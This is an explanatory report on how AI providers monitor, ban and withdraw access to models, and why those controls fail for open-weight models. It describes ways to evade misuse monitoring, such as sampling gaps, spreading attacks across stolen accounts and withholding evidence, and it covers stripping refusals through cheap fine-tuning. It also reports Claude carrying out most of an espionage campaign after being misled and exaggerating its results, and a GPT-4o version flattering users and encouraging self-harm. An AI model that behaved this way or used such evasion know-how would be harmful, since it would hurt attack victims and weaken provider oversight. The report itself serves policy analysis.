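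Suppose a thief steals an employee's login at a hospital group with ZDR and uses it to prepare a cyberattack. OpenAI's automated systems still check each exchange as it happens. According to Convective, which read OpenAI's implementation guide, the system stores an exchange if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it.

OpenAI's system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the hospital group's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where they expire after 30 days. The hospital group must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and each record's location, but no copy of the records. If the hospital group has turned on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record.

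OpenAI's automated systems then examine related records together. They have to read the text to do this, so customer-managed keys can hide it from OpenAI's staff but not from the software. If the software finds a likely attack, the hospital group receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. The hospital group can look up the exchanges in its own systems, discover that the employee was on holiday, and cancel the login. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to restrict the account. The hospital group can appeal that decision and choose what evidence to share.

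The weak point is the decision about what to store. If every step of an attack looks innocent, the classifiers may not refer any of the exchanges, and only sampling will preserve them. If the system sampled 1% of exchanges at random, it would have about a 1.7% chance of storing at least two of an attacker's 20 unflagged exchanges. A classifier that refers anything faintly suspicious would make this much more likely, but the system would also store more of the hospital group's legitimate work.

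OpenAI's documentation also describes a version called Private Retention, in which OpenAI holds the encrypted records itself. OpenAI can require this for particular models and customers after written notice, even for customers approved for ZDR. Its staff may not review the content unless the law requires it. A customer that chose ZDR to keep its data out of OpenAI's hands may therefore be unable to use a new model on the same terms.

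### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's system would handle the stolen login similarly, but with a broader set of records. Anthropic describes software that analyses a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked credentials.

The hospital group can keep the monitoring data in its own account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic runs the detection software. In a statement on Anthropic's page, Wells Fargo describes the arrangement as the bank keeping custody of its data while Anthropic looks for misuse. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and reading the data.

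Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are each optional, so a customer that chooses only customer-owned storage may still have Anthropic's reviewers looking at flagged conversations. With fully automated review, flags go straight to the customer and no Anthropic employee has to read them. The customer then needs its own staff to deal with the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A large bank already has such a team, but a small law firm may not.

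| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with every option on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records stored | All prompts and answers | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling policy selects | Monitoring data from a rolling window of traffic |
| Location | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | The customer's own cloud storage | The customer's own cloud storage |
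| Encryption keys | Customer-managed keys optional for eligible organisations | With customer-managed keys, OpenAI can't decrypt records using its key alone | Managed by the customer |
| What reads the records | Anthropic's software, then approved staff if it flags something | OpenAI's software | Anthropic's software |
| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |
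| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |

### When the customer is the abuser

Leaving the investigation to the customer makes sense if the customer is the victim. The hospital group knows its employees and their duties far better than OpenAI or Anthropic does, and it wants to catch the thief. The case is realistic, since Anthropic says it has seen misuse involving credentials stolen from business customers.

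The arrangement works much less well if the people running the account are misusing it. A front company that receives an alert about its own attack has no reason to investigate, and it learns that the provider's software has detected something. Both companies reduce this risk by limiting the new systems to customers they consider eligible. Anthropic also normally requires retention for vetted access to its security tools, so most customers with the loosest safeguards can't avoid retention.

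Under OpenAI's design, OpenAI learns the alert's category and severity, so a dishonest customer can't hide the alert from it. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says OpenAI's and Anthropic's August positions differed over who holds the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert.

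An alert is a poor basis for a ban if OpenAI can't see the exchanges that triggered it. Most alerts may be false alarms, and a security firm's routine work may trigger a "severe" cyber alert. OpenAI can ask for the exchanges, but the customer decides what to hand over, so an attacker could supply only the harmless ones. OpenAI's index should help reveal omissions because it shows how many records ought to exist, but it can't show what a missing record contained.

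OpenAI has a stronger power for such cases, called Safety Retention. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from a customer's use of a model. It may then keep the exchanges that its classifiers flag as possible violations, and its staff may read them. But OpenAI must notify the customer in writing before making this change. A customer who is misusing the model can then stop or move to another provider, and OpenAI can't recover earlier exchanges that it didn't keep. The power is probably more useful for driving such customers away than for proving what they did.

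Anthropic does not explain in its announcement what happens if a customer ignores a flag, or whether Anthropic receives any version of it. Under the temporary ZDR arrangement, Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic. If they also apply under the new system, an abusive customer could still lose access for exchanges that are suspicious on their own. The gap would be attacks that only become visible over time, which the stored records are meant to catch.

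### Linking activity across customers

An attacker may also spread the work over several organisations. Suppose the thief has stolen logins at the hospital group and at an accounting firm, and does half of the preparation through each. The records are then in two stores, each with its own set of keys. Neither victim can see the other's half, and the provider's staff can't read either half.

Both companies say they want to catch coordination between accounts. Linking two accounts at the same bank is fairly simple because the bank controls its records and keeps them all in one place. Comparing the text of a hospital's conversations with an accounting firm's is harder because the provider's software would need permission to decrypt both. In their announcements, the companies promise detection across accounts but don't explain whether that includes comparing content from separate customers.

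The provider can still compare information other than content. OpenAI's documentation distinguishes customer content from "system data", which includes account details, metadata and usage statistics. Anthropic relied heavily on such data when it traced the fraudulent accounts that were copying Claude. OpenAI could also notice that two customers had triggered the same category of alert on the same evening. These comparisons would work best against hundreds of accounts opened by one group. They would help much less against the thief with two stolen logins, because those accounts belong to real organisations with their own payment cards, and two similar alerts could easily be a coincidence.

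Gogia notes that a system that detects behaviour over time has to store something, even if it does not keep the original text. Storing less limits what the system can link. If it keeps only a category and a severity for each alert, it can count alerts but can't detect that one customer's question continued where another's had stopped.

### What outsiders can check

Customers have to take much of this on trust. Gogia considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible and sees verification as the hard part. The subject was already sensitive when the new systems appeared, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently faced public disputes over what data their systems accessed and kept (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

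A customer can see which records arrive in its storage, and its access logs should show when the provider's software reads them. The logs don't show what happens to the text after the software decrypts it. Kerner explains that companies have long encrypted data in storage and in transit, but a model needs the plain text to process a prompt.

Confidential computing addresses this part of the problem by running the provider's software in an area of the hardware that is isolated from the rest of the machine and from the provider's own administrators. Before sending data, the customer's computer requests a cryptographic measurement of that software, a step called remote attestation. If the measurement matches a version the customer trusts, the computer sends the data. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports a possible weakness in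 the attestation step.

Other companies have made some of these checks available to outsiders. WhatsApp's Private Processing lets an AI model summarise messages that WhatsApp and its parent company, Meta, are not supposed to read. Before connecting, the user's device compares the measurement with a ledger kept by a third party (Meta, 2025). Meta also hired the security firm NCC Group to assess the message summaries, and the report is public (NCC Group, 2025). Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to publish all the software that runs its Model Vault service, so that independent auditors can confirm that the service doesn't log or export customers' data.

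OpenAI and Anthropic have both studied these methods. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for a service with attested software and restricted operator access. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, argues that encryption and attestation can give stronger guarantees than a written policy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates as unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because each one changes the measurement that attestation checks. If a provider retrained its misuse classifiers every few weeks, someone would have to approve each new version, or customers would have to trust whatever the provider installed.

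Attestation can show which program read the hospital group's records, but not whether that program would have caught the thief. To judge that, outsiders would have to test the detection software against realistic attacks. Cohere plans to publish its own software, but the provider has good reason not to publish its detection software, since an attacker could study it too. Confidential testing by an auditor or a government institute would avoid that problem, although customers would then have to trust the tester as well as the provider.

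## Suspending, banning and withdrawing access

An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. The provider can respond in several ways, and mistakes generally do more harm when the response is more severe.

| Response | What happens | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Error on one request | The customer gets an error message instead of an answer | An honest user loses one answer |
| Temporary suspension | One user or a whole organisation loses access for a time | Work stops, perhaps for colleagues who did nothing suspicious |
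| Permanent ban | The account holder loses access unless an appeal succeeds | An honest customer has to persuade the provider to reopen the account |
| Warning to victims or other companies | They look for the attacker in their own systems | They waste time, and other companies may distrust an innocent customer |
| Report to the police | Officers may investigate the user | Officers may question someone who was writing a crime novel |
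| Withdrawal of a model | Every customer loses it | Everyone loses a tool because of a few people, or because of nobody |

### OpenAI's rules for suspicious security work

Under its published rules, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to API models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, if a user's requests pass its threshold for suspicious activity. Further requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". If a security firm has 200 testers using one of these models and doesn't use per-user identifiers, one tester's requests may cause all 200 to lose access.

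The suspension appears to last a week, because OpenAI tells customers who need access back before "the 7-day period ends" to contact support. The page gives no other appeal procedure, no deadline for a reply and no description of what evidence would persuade OpenAI, so a firm responding to an attack might not get the model back until the week is over.

OpenAI does not publish the thresholds either. Attackers could use published thresholds to stay just below the limit, but without them an honest tester can't tell how close they are to a suspension.

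For customers with zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI can also block individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer, and suspend the customer if the activity continues. It probably adds this check because it has less stored material to review later. ZDR customers may therefore face more interruptions in exchange for the added privacy.

### Millions of bans and few appeals

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 for the same months of 2025.

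Misuse probably did not grow sixteenfold in a year. Reseller networks open accounts by the thousand, so one operator can add many bans to the total. The 2026 page also mentions violations of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions, while the 2025 page mentioned only its usage policy. If the company now counts bans for all of these, the total includes people whose only violation was using Claude from a restricted country.

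Few banned users appeal. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a site for software developers, quotes Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025: 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. That is about one appeal for every 28 bans, and about 3% of appeals succeeded.

These figures are weak evidence of how many bans were mistaken. Someone running hundreds of throwaway accounts has no reason to appeal, and an honest user may open an account with a competitor instead. The low success rate of appeals could mean that the bans were accurate or that reviewers rarely change their minds.

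### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-documented case of a provider shutting down an attack began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

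The operators chose the targets and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or produced passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

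The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is much faster than a person could work. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second and corrected the figure the next day.

Anthropic investigated the extent of the campaign over the next ten days. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. The warnings mattered because a ban does not remove an attacker from a network they have already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the operators had passed their access to some victims on to other teams, who might not need Claude.

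Anthropic does not give a start date for the campaign, so it is unclear how long the attackers worked before anyone noticed. That length of time would be the most useful measure of how well the monitoring performed. The attackers had at least enough time to break into several organisations.

Afterwards, Anthropic improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began building prototype systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later compared the group, GTG-1002, with other accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. GTG-1002 had the highest possible risk score, 100, but it used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users, so a monitoring system that only counted techniques could easily have ranked it as ordinary. It stood out because its software let Claude link the stages of an attack with little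 supervision.

### What the providers caught in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of the most serious, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to run much of an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operator stole mail from drone manufacturers and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reports linking the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

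Anthropic also found people with far fewer resources running large operations. In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media organisations and related bodies, and got inside at least 14 of them. A separate Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations, and two of its operators were undergraduates.

The activist worked for a month using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stolen keys make suspension harder to use fairly, because suspending the account cuts off both the thief and the company that owns the key.

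A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

A classifier can catch a request about dual-use research, but it can't establish whether the user means harm. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to find changes that would help chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread and evade the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. The company does not claim that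 the scientists meant harm.

The request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform disguised its location and used a zero-data-retention (ZDR) service that hid the content of its requests. A second researcher, studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers kept this work off its stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker ones had given mostly clerical help. Limiting this researcher to weaker models may have prevented more harm than the eventual ban.

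Fraud can be hard to recognise from single exchanges. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. In two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The studio also used other companies' models for tasks such as suggesting replies and editing pictures.

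OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes several covert influence operations. According to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's case study *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a network that advertised jobs in Cambodia and may have contacted hundreds of potential victims. The scammers discussed people who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

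Copying has also grown since February, when Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of it. The company now attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, over nine times the total it first reported for all three.

### Where banned users go

Some banned users return almost immediately. The operator of the platform for life scientists was back within days of the May bans and soon had new subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba had a second pool ready. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation of probable Russian origin returned after an earlier disruption.

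Others move to a different model. Anthropic says that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills because the safeguards got in the way. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to a competitor's model, which they considered less well protected. The life scientists' platform began sending sensitive biology requests to more permissive models. OpenAI found that a Chinese influence operator used more than one company's models. In cases like these, misuse of one provider's model can fall while the user's project continues elsewhere.

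A ban may also come too late. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished platform uses local models and kept running. The ban could only stop the consultant from using Claude to develop it further.

The cases providers publish are not a representative sample. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it has found. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but chose them because Anthropic knew enough about their methods to classify them. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They believe attackers are using AI in more dangerous ways, but accept that better detection may explain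 part of the increase.

The reports also cannot include misuse that nobody noticed. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. This could be because their stronger safeguards worked or because attackers escaped detection. Fable had also been on sale for less than three months of the reporting period.

Outside evidence supports some of the cases. Microsoft published its own report in July on a technique used in the Russian espionage campaign. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner tipped Anthropic off about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved. The tip makes the case more credible, but it also shows that Anthropic's monitoring had not found the account first.

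Companies are also difficult to compare. Anthropic publishes a count of banned accounts, whereas OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. A network may have two accounts or thousands, so these figures are not enough to determine which company catches more misuse.

### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

A provider can identify a dangerous user, ban the account and still fail to prevent harm. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. The employees who reviewed the account had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police.

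CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed its staff considered a police referral. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* states that some of these employees wanted to contact the police but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson, a law firm that has publicly criticised OpenAI, based this claim on press reports.

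The disagreement was over OpenAI's threshold for a referral, which required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning in what it could see at the time. OpenAI also argued that reporting users too readily could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that the company contacted them about the account only after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

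The threshold was poorly suited to the evidence a chatbot company has. People planning violence may never tell a chatbot whom they intend to attack, how or when. A reviewer who waits for all three details will miss some real threats, although a much lower threshold would produce the ambiguous reports that the law professor Diab warned about.

OpenAI had already begun to change its criteria before the shooting, with help from specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers can now refer a user when there may be a risk of imminent violence, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under the new rules.

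The ban also failed to stop the attacker from opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but it did not catch this one. The company discovered the account only after the police released the attacker's name, and then reported it.

O'Leary promised better detection of people who return after a ban, regular reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems, and a direct contact for Canadian police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW.

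Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack, since the police already had other reasons for concern about the user. The courts may have to consider that question. According to The New York Times (2026), victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, arguing that the company should have notified the police.

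### Switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every customer, three days after releasing them. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it had received an export control directive from the US government that barred any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

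Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for Americans too and left its older models running.

More identity checks would have solved only part of the problem. Anthropic accepts driving licences as proof of identity, but they usually don't state nationality, and many foreign residents of the United States hold them. Anthropic also can't see which employee of a business customer sent a request through a shared API key.

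The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that customers might themselves have to check the nationality of their staff and contractors, possibly including anyone who used the models indirectly through an internal tool. The firm described the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

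Anthropic disputed the order's grounds from the start. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter cited national security without giving details and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the concern to be the Amazon researchers' technique, and argued that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new models.

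Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI in China, was among the weaker models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's later tests. The order did not cover it. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The government still had some reason to worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic had offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. If the Amazon technique had led to a broader bypass, the public could have gained abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic's tests showed what the technique had achieved, but could not rule out a worse one.

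Even so, a nationality rule was poorly suited to that danger. An American criminal could have used the same technique, while the order barred foreign security workers who posed no threat. Most of the public detail about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, so the government may have had evidence it did not share.

On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1, starting with its own services. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

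The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had already trained the stricter classifier that blocked the Amazon technique. It also promised to:

- give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release;
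- notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

None of these published commitments requires Anthropic to sort its users by nationality. If the government issued the same order again, the company might have to switch the models off for everyone a second time. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

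## Why these controls do not reach downloaded weights

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 on the day the government's order arrived because every copy ran on servers it or its cloud partners controlled. About six weeks later, on July 27, 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. If a government had objected the next day, Moonshot could have closed its own service and deleted the files from its download page, but it could not have switched off the copies people already had.

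NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, wrote in a 2024 report that developers who publish weights "give up control over and visibility into" what users do with them. They can't moderate that use or revoke access. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, took the same view in its July 2026 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It wrote that developers who release weights permanently lose the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access or withdraw the model.

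### Control by control

| Control | What it needs from the provider's server | What happens when the model runs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | An account that the customer must use to reach the model | The model runs for anyone who has the file |
| Request filter | A classifier that the customer can't bypass | The user decides whether to run a filter |
| Activity log | A record of exchanges that the provider holds | Any record is on the user's machine, and the user can delete it |
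| Linking of accounts | Records from many accounts in one place | There are no accounts to compare |
| Suspension | A server that can reject the customer's key | There is no key to reject |
| Security update | One central copy that the provider can replace for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, but users can keep the old one |
| Withdrawal | Control of the machines that run the model | The developer can close its own service, but existing copies still work |

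If the group behind the September 2025 espionage campaign had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, Anthropic would have had no traffic to notice and no accounts to ban. Anthropic also could not have warned the victims, who would have had to discover the intrusions themselves.

Developers also cannot replace copies of a model that users have already downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version for everyone. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If testers found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but each user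 would have to install it. An honest business that heard about the fault would probably do so, but someone who found the fault useful would keep the old file.

Customer vetting also ends when the weights are released. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that after two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which puts almost no limits on use. The delay may have given the partners a short head start, but after it anyone could download the model, including criminals.

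How much protection a release removes depends on how much the hosted version had. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the hosted Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The safeguards did not stop the model from trying to write exploits or attack networks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a small simulated network with weak defences. Releasing the weights therefore removed no effective filter against requests like these. But Moonshot could still have added one to the hosted version or closed an attacker's account, and it can do neither for a downloaded copy.

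### Safeguards that come with the weights

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, and can publish a filter alongside it. Both safeguards are useful to a school that wants a safe homework helper, but they do much less to stop a user who wants to remove them.

On a user's own machine, a separate filter runs only if the user wants it to, and Casper and colleagues call such tools "trivial" to disable. The user can also leave out probes like Anthropic's, since these are additions to the model too.

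Refusals are harder to leave out because they are part of the weights. The model first learns chemistry from a huge amount of text. Later training teaches it to decline questions about nerve agents but does not remove its knowledge of chemistry. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this training as "behavioral, not epistemic". Fine-tuning, which can adapt a model to legal drafting or a minority language, can also undo the refusals.

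Removing a model's safety training takes little data or money. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a governance paper, collects several older results. One team removed a model's safety behaviour with roughly 100 training examples, and another undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. *Guardrails Under Test* gives a refusal rate of about 1% after a $200 effort of this kind. Those models are old, but recent work has found similar results. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on about 1,000 harmless examples cut open-weight models' safety scores by more than 60% on average.

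Honest users can do some of this damage by accident. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose may weaken its safeguards, and that standard tests often miss the change. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may therefore give its customers a less cautious model without knowing it.

Some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, which can remove the models' protections. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who did this to a closed model, but argues that removal is far cheaper with public weights. The published prices don't clearly support that. *Guardrails Under Test* mentions a commercial hosted model that lost its safety behaviour after fine-tuning on ten examples for a few dollars. Hosting matters more after the protections are removed, because a provider that discovers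 the altered model can delete it and close the account. Ansari points out that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, but those on the platform can persist. The provider's filters can therefore still check requests to the altered model.

Removing a model's safety training can drastically change its answers. Tech Against Terrorism put single questions about terrorist activity to 27 models, including two whose safety training had been deliberately removed. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Many of the other models also did badly, since only 57% of all responses were full refusals. However, Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked with Anthropic's Claude as the safest. An open-weight model can apparently be as strict as a good hosted one when it is released, but its developer can't stop people from removing its safety training afterwards.

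Refusals are harder to remove from larger models, and the altered versions can perform worse. But people have removed refusals from large models within days of their release, and *Guardrails Under Test* reports a successful removal on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026 with its safety restrictions removed, and that the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Some developers now use training methods meant to make refusals harder to remove.

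### Copies that nobody can recall

Anyone who wants a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already altered. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, the largest download site for open-weight models. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The number of people involved is probably far smaller, since one user or automated system can download the same model many times. A few very popular models also raise the average, and even the tenth most popular had over 2.5 million downloads.

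10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original, identified between January 2024 and March 2026. Compression lets a model run on cheaper hardware. The copies mostly come from different people, as only 24% of those who removed safeguards also repackaged models. If Hugging Face deletes an original, its copies are likely to survive in other people's accounts and on other download sites.

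Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. One of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. That removed about 11% of the copies 10a Labs had counted but did not affect files that people had already downloaded.

About 41% of the altered models listed have between 3 billion and 8 billion weights, which makes them small enough for laptops and home graphics cards and far less capable than Fable 5 or GPT-6. But the number of newly altered models published each month rose from about 89 before November 2025 to about 338 afterwards, as automated tools made the work easier.

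It is often hard to tell what these models are used for. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended them, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine". That may be true, and many users may only want a chatbot that doesn't lecture them. The provider of a hosted model could find out by looking at the traffic, but the uses of a downloaded model are mostly invisible unless somebody publishes an application or leaves evidence of using the model in a crime.

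This ambiguity also makes it hard for Hugging Face to decide what to delete. Its rules ban models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model that never refuses may not have been designed for either. In early October 2026, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still offered other altered models, including another version of GLM-5.3.

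The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes taking files down as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, who may give up if the obvious site no longer has the file. But a determined person will look elsewhere. NTIA gave the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so no single company can remove the file from the network.

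Public weights may also make hosted models less safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers can use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones. They can test attacks for months on their own machines without a provider noticing, and send the hosted model a suspicious request only when they expect it to work.

### Four kinds of access to weights

When a copy of a model is outside the developer's servers, whether it was released openly or leaked, how much control remains over it depends on who runs it and how they got it.

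| Type of access | Identity check | Filtering and logging | Suspension | Update or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully local copy | None | Only if the user wants it | None | The user decides |
| Open-weight model served by a cloud company | The cloud company can require one | The cloud company can do both | The cloud company can suspend the customer, who can go to another host | The cloud company can change or withdraw its own service |
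| Download page that asks for a name or licence | Once, before the download | None after the download | The page can refuse later downloads | The page can change its files, but not users' copies |
| Stolen weights of a closed model | None on the stolen copy | Only if the thief wants it | None on the stolen copy | The developer can change only the copies it controls |

Like any other provider, a cloud company that serves an open-weight model over the internet can check customers' identities, scan their requests and close their accounts, even if the model no longer refuses anything. The model's developer can do none of this unless it is also the host.

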